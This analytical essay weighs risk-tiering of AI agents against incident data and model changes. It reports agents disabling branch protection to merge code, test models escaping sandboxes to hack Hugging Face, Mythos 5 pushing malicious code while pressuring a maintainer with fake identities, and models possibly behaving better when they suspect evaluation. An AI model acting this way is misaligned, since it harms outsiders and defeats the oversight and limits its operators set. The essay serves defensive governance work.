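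Pooling incidents by configuration could get around part of this problem. Each agent is unique, but thousands share a platform, a model version and a set of tools, so an incident could count as evidence about that combination. Platform operators such as Microsoft are in the best position to try this, but they would need customers to report incidents. They would also have to avoid the blind spot in the EPSS training data, because a model trained mostly on incidents from the high tier, where reviewers look hardest, would keep directing reviewers to the same agents.

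## Incidents from agents that looked low-risk

A screen can rank every agent correctly and still leave most incidents in the low tier, because the low tier contains so many more agents. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this effect in medicine in 1981 and 1985. In one of his examples, older mothers had a much higher risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but mothers aged 40 and above accounted for only 13% of cases. Mothers under 30 accounted for half, because they had far more of the babies.

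Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox. *Distribution of Major Health Risks* finds the pattern in several major diseases, including stroke and ischaemic heart disease. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* concludes that a programme aimed at high-risk people would miss most future cases of dementia. It cites a study by Kivimaki and colleagues in which 84% to 91% of cases arose among people the risk scores had rated as normal. That study used a cut-off chosen to keep false alarms low, which makes misses more likely.

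The paradox does not hold for every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that concentrating on the high-risk group can be more efficient if many of the cases arise in that group. Whether the paradox holds for agents depends on how much riskier the high tier is.

### More incidents from safer agents

Most things that go wrong with agents are much less serious than the harm in the earlier example with 50 dangerous agents. An agent deletes the wrong folder, emails the wrong customer or takes a service down for an hour. Suppose that 1% of high-tier agents and 0.05% of low-tier agents cause an ordinary incident like this each year. The organisation with 100,000 agents can then expect

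2,000 × 0.01 = 20 incidents from the high tier, and

98,000 × 0.0005 = 49 incidents from the low tier.

A high-tier agent is 20 times as likely as a low-tier agent to cause an incident, so the screen has sorted the agents well, but 71% of the incidents still come from the low tier.

The low tier has 49 times as many agents, so it produces more incidents unless a high-tier agent is more than 49 times as likely to cause one. In the example of serious harm, a high-tier agent was about 58 times as likely to be dangerous, so the high tier contained slightly more than half of the dangerous agents. Nobody has measured this ratio for real agents.

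Reviewers are still more useful in the high tier, because reviewing its 2,000 agents covers the sources of 20 incidents, while reviewing 2,000 random low-tier agents covers the source of one. But a measure that reaches every low-tier agent at once could prevent more incidents than either kind of review. If a platform made its agents ask before deleting anything, and this halved the low tier's incident rate, it would prevent 24 or 25 incidents a year, compared with 20 from perfect reviews of the whole high tier. Rose similarly estimated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would cut the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30%.

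### Whether limited access keeps losses small

The best defense of triage is that these counts treat a lost afternoon and a lost customer database as equal. Low-tier agents have limited access, which limits the damage an incident can do. For example, an agent with a $200 budget cannot run up a $47,000 bill (both figures come from *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev's 2026 analysis for the security vendor Cyera). If these limits hold, low-tier agents could cause most of the incidents but hardly any of the damage.

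The size of this effect depends on how losses are distributed. Losses from accidents are often heavy-tailed, which means that a few very large ones make up most of the total. Suppose that the chance of an incident costing more than x dollars is

√(1,000 / x), for any x of at least $1,000.

Half of all incidents then cost less than $4,000, but one in ten costs more than $100,000 and one in 100 costs more than $10 million. If no incident can cost more than C dollars, the average cost is 2√(1,000 × C) − 1,000 dollars.

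Let the most a high-tier incident can cost be $100 million. The average is then about $631,000, and the 20 high-tier incidents cost $12.6 million a year. The low tier's share of the damage depends on its own cap:

| Most a low-tier incident can cost | Average low-tier incident | All 49 low-tier incidents | Low tier's share of all losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $5,300 | $0.3 million | 2% |
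| $1 million | $62,000 | $3.1 million | 19% |
| $17 million | $260,000 | $12.7 million | 50% |
| $100 million | $631,000 | $30.9 million | 71% |

The defence is very strong with a cap of $10,000, and it holds even if the cap sometimes fails. If the cap fails in one low-tier incident in 50, or about once a year, the low tier's expected losses more than triple but are still about 6% of the total. The cap would have to fail in 40% of low-tier incidents before the two tiers had equal expected losses.

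A single uncapped loss of $20 million would still exceed an average year's losses in the high tier and equal 77 years of properly capped losses in the low tier. An organisation with one cap failure a year would see a low-tier loss of that size about once in 140 years, compared with once in seven years for the high tier. Across 500 such organisations, though, low-tier agents would cause three or four of these losses a year.

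Past losses are also weak evidence of whether the caps work. About two-thirds of the uncapped incidents in this example cost less than $10,000, so a faulty cap usually looks just like a working one. A manager who has seen only small losses from the low tier for several years has learned little about the worst case. Trying to make an agent exceed its cap would be a much more informative test.

### Harm without an attacker

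Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, the security press and practitioners' posts. They used a Claude model to clean and group the reports, then reviewed the results manually. They verified 344 incidents relevant to companies. In 188 of these (55%), an AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

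The exact counts deserve little weight. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents instead of 188, and the number of deletions is 65 in the text and 69 in the chart. Halamish and Tokarev also acknowledge that dramatic incidents are more likely to become public. Their broad finding that coding agents often delete things probably holds.

They found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to companies giving agents more freedom, not to more capable models. But coding agents also gained users and better models over the same period, and journalists had more reason to look for such stories, so a count of incidents can't show how much each of these contributed.

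For *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to collect 253 reports and compare them with more detailed sources, and had to correct 76 of them. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 had caused harm in real use. Sixty-two of those involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent reads. By contrast, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrations by security researchers.

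The figure of 62 out of 72 probably overstates the share of harm that has no attacker, because a company notices at once when its database disappears but may never find out that somebody has copied it. The result still matters for triage, because one reason to score external reach is that outsiders can attack an agent through its outside contacts. If much of the harm needs no attacker, an agent with no outside contacts can still do plenty of damage inside the company.

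Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. For nearly all of them, they made a second version without the hazard reported as the cause, such as a test database shared with the live site. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. These rates come from situations that had already gone wrong once, so they don't measure how often an average agent fails.

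One of the rebuilt incidents shows how an access cap can fail. In September 2026, the Australian government began investigating an OpenAI agent's access to government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics. In the rebuilt version, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and in none of the 30 control sessions. An owner could overlook the saved sign-in and honestly register such an agent as reading public statistics.

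Larger collections exist, but their sizes depend mostly on what they count as an incident. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) screened 3,754 records from two public repositories and kept 695 incidents involving agents and the people they deal with. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files, across 13 frameworks. Calculating a failure rate from either total would also require the number of agents in use.

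None of these studies reports the tier an agent had before its incident. In principle, somebody could infer it from the agent's access, but the public records don't give enough detail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records, including 92 failures with no adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. It lists the tools an agent could use as "unknown" in all 487. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent security products, which gives it a reason to collect alarming cases, but that probably doesn't explain the missing tool data.

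### Risky actions in everyday use

Data from everyday use are less biased towards dramatic incidents, though they record risky behaviour instead of harm. *Most risky AI agent behavior needs no attacker* (Zorz, 2026) reports figures from Pluto Security, a vendor that monitors agents at work. In September and October 2026, its software produced 74,037 findings that it rated medium risk or higher. Of these, 55% involved agents misusing tools they had legitimate access to, and under 1% were prompt injections that hijacked an agent's goal.

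In one case, a developer asked a coding agent to merge a change into a project, but the project's protection rules blocked the merge. The agent switched off the protection, merged the change and switched the protection back on. Its permissions allowed every step. Even an accurate list of those permissions would not have revealed a problem, because many useful coding agents can also change protection rules.

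Pluto's ratings are automatic, and a finding does not mean an incident occurred. The 55% also depends on what the software looks for. Pluto also reports that 94% of organisations with heavy agent use had run a session with permission prompts switched off. This is less alarming than it sounds, because these organisations run at least 1,000 sessions a month and one such session was enough to count.

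The most useful figures for triage compare sessions by what they produced. When a session produced code, Pluto rated it medium risk or higher 10.2% of the time. The rate was nearly the same, 10.6%, when the session built an automation or another agent, but only 3.2% when the output was something else, such as a document or a message. An organisation could easily record what each session produces, which would help because code execution barely affects an agent's tier in the schemes described earlier.

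However, it would not separate safe agents from dangerous ones. A code-writing session is only about three times as likely to be rated risky as a session with other output. If an organisation has more than about three sessions with other output for each code-writing session, those other sessions will account for most of the risky sessions in the two groups combined. This is Rose's paradox again. Pluto's director of security research says that risk depends more on what people build than on who builds it. The published figures are not broken down by role, so they do not test the part about who builds it.

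Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is more reassuring. It analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers run on Anthropic's models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

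About 8,000 actions in this sample, or 0.8%, were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day would take four irreversible actions a day. Most of them would be exactly what its user wanted, but checking them all would take a person a lot of time.

Anthropic also had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions. Most groups were low-risk, autonomy varied widely, and few groups scored high on both. Agents that monitored computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and those that sent meeting reminders averaged 7.6 and 1.7. Agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. This is good news for triage, since it suggests people seldom give agents the most freedom on the most dangerous tasks.

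But these risk scores mainly reflect how much harm an action would do if it went wrong, so they have the same gap as most triage schemes. They can also look odd. Agents that traded cryptocurrency on their own averaged only 2.2, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The riskiest example it lists, planting disguised code to steal access keys, was probably a security test.

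Anthropic could only examine calls one at a time, so it could miss cases like the protected project. Switching off a rule, merging a change and switching the rule back on might each look routine, and the problem appears only in the sequence. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so a person is less likely to be watching when an agent can combine many steps.

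### Six agents on the day before

Since no collection records tiers, the only way to compare tiers with incidents at present is to work backwards from individual cases. The rule here places an agent in the high tier if, on the day before its incident, it could do any of these things:

- read customer records or other confidential data in bulk
- contact people, or change systems, outside the organisation
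- change or delete a live production system

All other agents are low-tier. The rule uses each agent's actual access, as far as published accounts reveal it, rather than what its owner might have written on a form. This makes triage look better than it would in practice, because real records are often less accurate.

| Incident | Relevant access | Tier | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit coding agent, July 2025 | Production database | High | Deleted the database during a freeze on changes |
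| Claude Code on a developer's computer, October 2025 | The developer's own files | Low | Deleted the files, including weeks or months of work |
| Agent at Amazon's cloud division, AWS | Production environment | High | Outage of about 13 hours |
| OpenClaw personal assistant | A full mailbox | High | Deleted more than 200 emails |
| Meta's internal agent, March 2026 | Questions on an internal forum | Low | Exposed sensitive data to unauthorised staff for almost two hours |
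| PocketOS coding agent, April 2026 | Production database and backups | High | Deleted both within seconds |

The sample leaves out one incident that would have added a high-tier case. Halamish and Tokarev include the exposure of 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot, but they also say the records were in a publicly accessible database or interface, which could have exposed them whatever the agent did. The sample also omits the July 2026 attack by OpenAI test agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and breaches through connected tools.

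Access is a fairly good criterion here. The rule puts four of the six agents in the high tier, including all three that damaged production systems. The fourth, the OpenClaw assistant, did much less damage, so a high tier does not guarantee a large loss. According to Wang and colleagues, the assistant had been instructed only to suggest deletions but lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory.

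Putting the Replit agent in the high tier might have helped, because a reviewer who knew that it had production access would have had a good reason to check which database the software tests used. No classification feature records this. In their reconstruction, Wang and colleagues made two versions of the project, one with tests that used the production database and one with tests that used a temporary database. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 with the second.

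Between two and five of the six agents land in the low tier, depending on the rule and the quality of the records. If the rule covered only data sensitivity and external reach, the AWS agent would probably drop to the low tier, since it was an internal troubleshooting tool. If the owners had also registered the Replit and PocketOS agents simply as coding assistants for development work, those would drop too.

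The deletion on the developer's computer best fits the idea of capped losses. Adversa AI, a security vendor, reports that the developer, Mike Wolak, had left the permission system on, but that the system did not detect how much the command would delete before he approved it. The agent also tried to delete system directories, and the logs contain thousands of refusals. The loss was painful for Wolak, but the limits on the agent's access confined it to his files. The agent would have belonged in the high tier if the computer had also held production passwords.

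The Meta incident fits the idea much less well. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) adds that the colleague followed the advice, which exposed internal data about employees and users to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", the second-highest level on its scale.

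Security problems other than the agent reportedly contributed to the incident's severity. There was reportedly no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, and Meta told reporters that no user data was mishandled. The agent's tier is the least certain of the six, because it might have qualified for the high tier if it ran with all of the engineer's permissions.

The agent's own access seems to have mattered little, though. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* quotes Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". Kairinos has a product to sell, but the point is right. When an agent gives advice, the possible loss depends on the permissions of whoever follows it, so limiting the agent's access does not cap that loss.

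Kumar and colleagues have 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them involved real harm. The share is probably this high because people rarely report bad advice that did no damage.

A scheme could account for who acts on an agent's output and what those people can change. The score for banks in *Recursive Governance* comes close to this, since it gives an impact of 5 to an agent whose recommendations go to a person with real authority. But if that agent has three read-only internal tools and a person reads its logs daily, it scores only 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 9.6, well inside the lowest tier.

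Six hand-picked cases can show that an agent with modest access of its own can contribute to a serious incident, but not how often this happens. Even in a random sample, two low-tier cases out of six would be compatible with a true low-tier share anywhere from about 10% to 70%. These cases are far from random, because the news is more likely to cover a deleted production database than a deleted folder.

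The same six cases could even support triage, since four of them involved agents with high-tier access. If only 2% of agents had that access, a high-tier agent would be about 98 times as likely as a low-tier one to appear in the list, well above the ratio of 49 at which the high tier would produce most of the incidents. If 20% had it, which seems possible among coding agents, a high-tier agent would be eight times as likely to appear. But publicity inflates both ratios by an unknown amount.

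An organisation could get a much better answer from its own incidents by recording which tier each agent was in the day before its incident. With the 69 ordinary incidents a year in the first example, it could estimate the low tier's share of incidents to within about 11 percentage points after one year, provided that it looked equally hard for incidents in both tiers.

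## When the model becomes more capable and the record stays the same

An agent's danger depends on its access and on its model's capability and propensity, but most published schemes score only access. This matters little if capability and propensity hardly vary between models, or if limits on access hold whatever the model does. The best test of both conditions is to replace the model inside an agent and change nothing else.

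METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies a similar division, the detective's means, motive and opportunity, to agents inside AI companies. METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the exercise. The report covers agents that cause harm intentionally. "Motive" is the wrong word for ordinary accidents, where propensity has to include carelessness.

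As a rough formula,

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × damage

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of trying something its owner would forbid, a 10% chance of succeeding if it tries, and enough access to do $1 million of damage. Its expected harm is $1,000 a year. Now suppose the agent gets a more capable model but keeps the same permissions. If the new model succeeds half the time, the expected harm rises to $5,000 a year. If it is also better behaved and tries only a tenth as often, the expected harm falls to $500.

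The factors also affect each other. Some models avoid a forbidden route because of their values, and others because they lack the ability to take it. The logs look the same in both cases until a more capable model arrives that can take the route.

### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Clinton describes the agent from the November 2025 case in some detail. Anthropic built it to take over the paperwork when a security incident wakes an engineer at night. It had three tools: read-only access to production logs that contained no personal data, access to the messaging service Slack to open an incident channel and run the process, and the ability to draft a document for the review afterwards. Anthropic put its four standard questions to the agent:

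- Untrusted content: none. The agent read only Anthropic's own logs and internal messages, so an attacker would have needed an insider or a stolen account to plant instructions.
- Actions: it could read widely, but could write only new documents and Slack messages. It could not edit, delete, change permissions or contact outside systems.
- Blast radius: the worst outcome the reviewers could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines in a channel that was already locked down.
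- Observability: every action went to the security logs, where anything unexpected would surface within minutes.

Few useful agents could give better answers. On the scale for banks in *Recursive Governance*, this agent would score 11.2 out of 38, in the lowest tier, if its impact is 5 and a person reads its logs daily.

The agent first sent another agent a Slack message asking for a fix after Anthropic had moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5. It had diagnosed the problem from an error trace and done what its task required, so it considered how to get the problem fixed.

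The answer about actions was still accurate afterwards, because the agent had only posted a message, which it had always had permission to do. But permission to post in Slack also lets an agent ask anyone there, including other agents, for anything, and this agent had never used it that way with the older model. ARC has a dimension for control over other agents, and an assessor could have raised that score afterwards, but had little reason to do so before.

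The answer about blast radius did change. According to Clinton, the worst case is now a proposed code change that contains a line from the production logs. The blast radius is only slightly larger, but the reviewers had looked for the worst outcome and not thought of this one.

Clinton attributes the behaviour to the model's greater intelligence alone. This is plausible, since the behaviour appeared immediately after the switch, but a single event cannot prove that the new model was the cause. Opus 4 may never have been in the same position, with the fault identified and nobody there to fix it. Replaying the incident with both models would be a better test.

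### Why Anthropic found the episode reassuring

Clinton concludes that new abilities can appear inside an existing deployment, so organisations should limit access and actions without relying on what today's model cannot do. Clinton also says the controls worked. The request went through a Slack channel where people could see it, and a human had to review the fix before it reached production. Anthropic liked the result enough to make such requests between agents a regular part of its incident response.

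This is a strong argument for limiting access, but a much weaker one for using access to decide which agents to examine. The code review would have stopped a bad fix whichever tier the first agent was in. It was also a control on the second agent's work, so a reviewer who read only the first agent's record would have missed it. Anthropic learned why the agent had acted by reading its logs and written reasoning afterwards. An organisation with 98,000 low-tier agents may keep the same kinds of logs, but it probably has nobody to read them.

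Reviewers also have to read the code carefully. By July 2026, an internal system of the same kind as the second agent was writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff received for review. If reviewers skim because there is so much of it, review, which is the last control, will weaken as the agents become more capable.

This case makes two pieces of Clinton's advice look less safe. The first is that an agent that reads no untrusted content has near-zero agent-specific risk, so the organisation should move quickly. That is good advice about prompt injection, but this agent read no untrusted content and still surprised its owners. Most of the real harm in the collection by Wang and colleagues also involved no attacker. The second is to remove dangerous actions from an agent's tool list, on the ground that it will never attempt an action that is not there. Removing them helps, but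 the incident-response agent had no tool for writing code and still got code written by asking for it.

### Permitted reach and actual reach

An agent's record lists the external reach the agent is permitted, but how far it can actually get depends on how capable the model is and how well the barriers around it hold.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026). The models reached the internet anyway and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. They relied partly on a previously unreported software flaw, so even a perfect inventory of permissions and known weaknesses would not have shown the route. A registry that recorded the access OpenAI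 allowed would have understated what these models could reach.

The conditions were very different from ordinary office use. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, switched off its production filters, and set a task that called for advanced attacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. An agent that summarises invoices is not told to carry out attacks, and it probably runs on an older or smaller model. The incident proves that some models can get past a limit on reach, but it does not show how often an ordinary agent would try.

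The barrier can also be missing without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's test partner had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth at first because it had not realised that the models in another set of transcripts also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

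In these four cases the stated reach was wrong, which better records could fix, but what happened next depended on the model. Anthropic identifies two recurring faults: the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both faults are propensities of the model, so its permission settings would not reveal them.

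### The same access with different models

An incident in the same month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, comes closer to a controlled comparison. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so none of them had to escape. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models, with the developers' filters turned off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

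According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten runs were by Mythos 5, out of its 43 (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol had the other one, out of 35 (3%), and the remaining five models had none in 44. The gap may exaggerate the difference between models, because the runs were not independent; one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Some runs also had a faulty task description that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means. Still, a scheme based only on access would have scored all seven models the same.

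AISI also explains that it had allowed open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". AISI's job is to test models for dangerous abilities, yet it kept relying on an approval based on older models. A company that approved an agent two years ago and has changed its model four times since is unlikely to have reviewed its approval more promptly.

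AISI then tested the behaviour on a larger scale, placing eight models in 100 simulated scenarios (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each model had a hacking challenge with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge, and noted the main reason it gave when it held back.

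| Model | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

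The two zeros at the bottom probably mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. If an organisation replaced GPT-5.5 with a more capable model of similar inclinations, the rate might rise above zero. The rate for OpenAI's successive models rises from 0% to 7% to 32%, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may be part of the reason. The 32% is hard to interpret, though, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which may have changed its behaviour.

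Anthropic's own tests show a similar spread. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The sandbox was an isolated environment that Anthropic had weakened for the tests.

A difference of that size could undo the argument that low-tier losses stay small. In the earlier example, low-tier agents caused 49 incidents a year, each costing at most $10,000 as long as the cap on their access held. The low tier accounts for about 9% of all losses if the cap fails in 3.1% of those incidents, and 49% if it fails in 39%. This is only an illustration, because a sound cap should fail much less often than a weakened sandbox, and a model that uses an outside credential has not necessarily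 damaged anything. But a manager who relies on the cap should want to know which model the agents run on.

### How well anyone can measure propensity

If propensity varies this much, the natural step is to test for it and add the result to the record. A serious weakness of such tests is that models may behave better when they suspect one. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of the simulated runs, while Anthropic's later models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the later models' lower attack rates come from better behaviour or from better recognition of tests. The same doubt applies to the sandbox results, because Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

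Asking the model does not help much either. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues returned to the point in the original incident where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and simulated everything that followed. When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task without being asked, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

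A busy reviewer might well interview an agent, or have software do it, and Mythos 5 would often have passed. To learn how a model behaves in a long and frustrating task, somebody has to watch it do one. Reading its reasoning helps, but not always. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with bad arguments that the target was simulated, and a monitor that accepted those arguments would have let it continue.

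The developers face the same problem with much better information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

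The review was light, relying solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Catastrophic harm is also much more severe than an office agent's mistakes. But a company that buys access to a model sees far less of it than Anthropic does, so its entries for "propensity" on a registration form would mostly be guesses. METR's main reason for reassurance also gets weaker with each more capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

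Capability is somewhat easier to measure, but not easy. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, which were too easy to put an upper bound on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also at METR, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. This is less of an obstacle for triage than it sounds, because an organisation can rank its agents if it knows which of two models is more capable, even without an upper bound for either.

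### Adding capability to the score

The obvious remedy is to make capability one more classification feature. Whether this helps depends mostly on how many models the organisation uses.

If all 100,000 agents run on one model, a capability score cannot rank them, but a better model can raise the risk of the whole population without moving any agent to another tier. In the earlier example, 27 of the 50 dangerous agents were in the high tier. If a new model triples the number of dangerous agents in each tier, the high tier contains 81 and the low tier 69. Recall is still 54%, so a manager who watches recall sees no change, although three times as many dangerous agents now escape review.

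The additional dangerous agents may well not be split between the tiers in the same proportions as the earlier ones. Suppose that all 100 have unremarkable records, like the incident-response agent. The screen would put only about two of them in the high tier. Recall would fall to roughly a fifth, and no rule for combining the existing features would bring it back up.

The type of tool an agent has becomes more informative when the model improves, because a better model can do more with a code interpreter or a messaging account than with a single-purpose tool. Suppose one agent can do $1 million of damage through a single-purpose tool and has a 0.2% chance of doing so each year, with either the old model or the new one. Its expected harm is $2,000 a year. Another agent runs code and can do $500,000 of damage, and the new model raises its annual chance of doing so from 0.1% to 0.6%. Its expected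 harm rises from $500 to $3,000 a year, so it should now rank above the first. A capability score would miss this change because both agents run on the same model. Schemes that give code execution little weight should probably give it more, and raise that weight as models improve.

When agents run on different models, recording each agent's model directly helps rank them. Suppose a tenth of the 98,000 low-tier agents run on a model that causes ordinary incidents at ten times the rate of the others, and the low tier still has 49 incidents a year. Those 9,800 agents then cause about 26 of the 49. Reviewing 2,000 of them covers the sources of about five incidents, compared with one for 2,000 random low-tier agents. This is a large gain from recording one extra field, but still well short of the 20 incidents in the high tier.

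In this example the organisation could do better still by moving the 9,800 agents to the model that the others use. This would prevent about 23 incidents a year, more than perfect reviews of the whole high tier would, and nobody would have to review anything. An organisation can rarely make payroll data less sensitive, but it can often choose another model. However, it would be relying on the AISI rates, which come from hacking challenges with filters off, and the models might rank differently for agents that book travel or draft contracts.

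More capable models are not always more dangerous. Clinton reports that models get better at resisting prompt injection as they become more capable. Mythos 5.2 is newer than Mythos 5 and better at finding bugs, but it used outside credentials or files less than a tenth as often. A risk score that rose with capability would rate it riskier than Mythos 5. Propensity also doesn't change steadily from one version to the next. AISI found that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, continued sabotage that was already under way at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. Recording the exact model version, with whatever tests exist for it, is therefore more useful than recording a general capability grade, which would hide these differences.

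### What to do when the model changes

For a population on one model, stronger minimum controls for every agent, including the low tier, make more sense than adding another column to the score, since a change of model affects them all. AISI (2026) draws this conclusion about its own test environments, which it says must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The controls should not depend on the agent's instructions. Clinton warns that builders tend to remove long, careful prompts when a better model no longer needs them, and any safeguard written into the prompt then disappears too, though the agent's permissions would look the same as before.

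The other measure is to make a fresh assessment whenever the model changes. The organisation cannot review every agent again for each release, but it can test combinations of model, tools and data instead of individual agents. If 50 combinations cover most of the population and each takes 40 hours to test thoroughly, the work takes 2,000 hours, a quarter of the time needed to review the high tier once. The tests should include long tasks in which the permitted route fails, because the AISI results suggest that models differ on these tasks.

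It would also help to roll out a new model gradually, as Anthropic already does when it expands agents' access, by enabling a small group and watching the logs before going further. The organisation should check whether the new model changes whom the agents contact, which tools they use, and how often the controls block them. Incidents are too rare to serve as the test, because at the rate assumed earlier 1,000 low-tier agents cause one ordinary incident every two years. A comparison of behaviour would pick up an incident-response agent that messages a coding agent for the first time, even though nothing had gone wrong.

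All of this requires the organisation to know that the model has changed. Suppliers of finished agents may switch models without telling anyone, so the customer should ask for notice in the contract. Each agent's record should include the model's version, even if every agent runs the same version, because a change in that field should trigger the new tests.

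## Agents that are harmless alone and dangerous together

A new model, or the agents and accounts an agent is connected to, can make it more dangerous without changing its record. Triage schemes mostly score one agent at a time. But agents exchange messages, act with other people's permissions and run on the same models, so part of the danger comes from connections that no single agent's score reflects.

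### Completed paths

Suppose one agent can read staff salary records but can't send anything outside the company. Another can email customers but reads only the public product catalogue. Neither can leak the salaries alone, but if the first can message the second, the second could email them to a customer. This resembles an exploit chain, except that neither agent has a flaw and each has only the permissions its job requires.

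Narayanan and Nagaraj's score can miss this completely. Suppose nobody reviews either agent's individual actions, so both have autonomy 5. The salary agent only retrieves information, so it has impact 1, and its one tool is read-only. It scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 3.2. If the email agent has impact 3 and a sent email counts as irreversible, it scores 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11. Both scores are well inside the lowest tier. A single agent that did both jobs, with impact 9, would score 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 5.5 = 29.2, which is in the high tier.

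ARC handles this case better because a high score on either feature puts an agent in its much larger high tier. Completed paths are therefore mainly a problem for schemes that average or multiply the scores, or that require both features in the same agent.

Nobody can review the connections one by one. A thousand agents form 499,500 possible pairs, and at four hours a pair, reviewing them all would take about 1,100 person-years, compared with just over two for reviewing the agents individually. But most pairs don't matter. If 100 of the agents read sensitive data and 50 others can write outside, only 5,000 pairs can directly carry that data out, and software can find the indirect paths by following links from agent to agent.

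Knowing which links exist is harder, because two agents can exchange data through a shared folder, a ticket queue or a chat channel without anyone declaring a connection. Anthropic's incident-response agent gained a working link to a coding agent by using its existing messaging permission in a new way.

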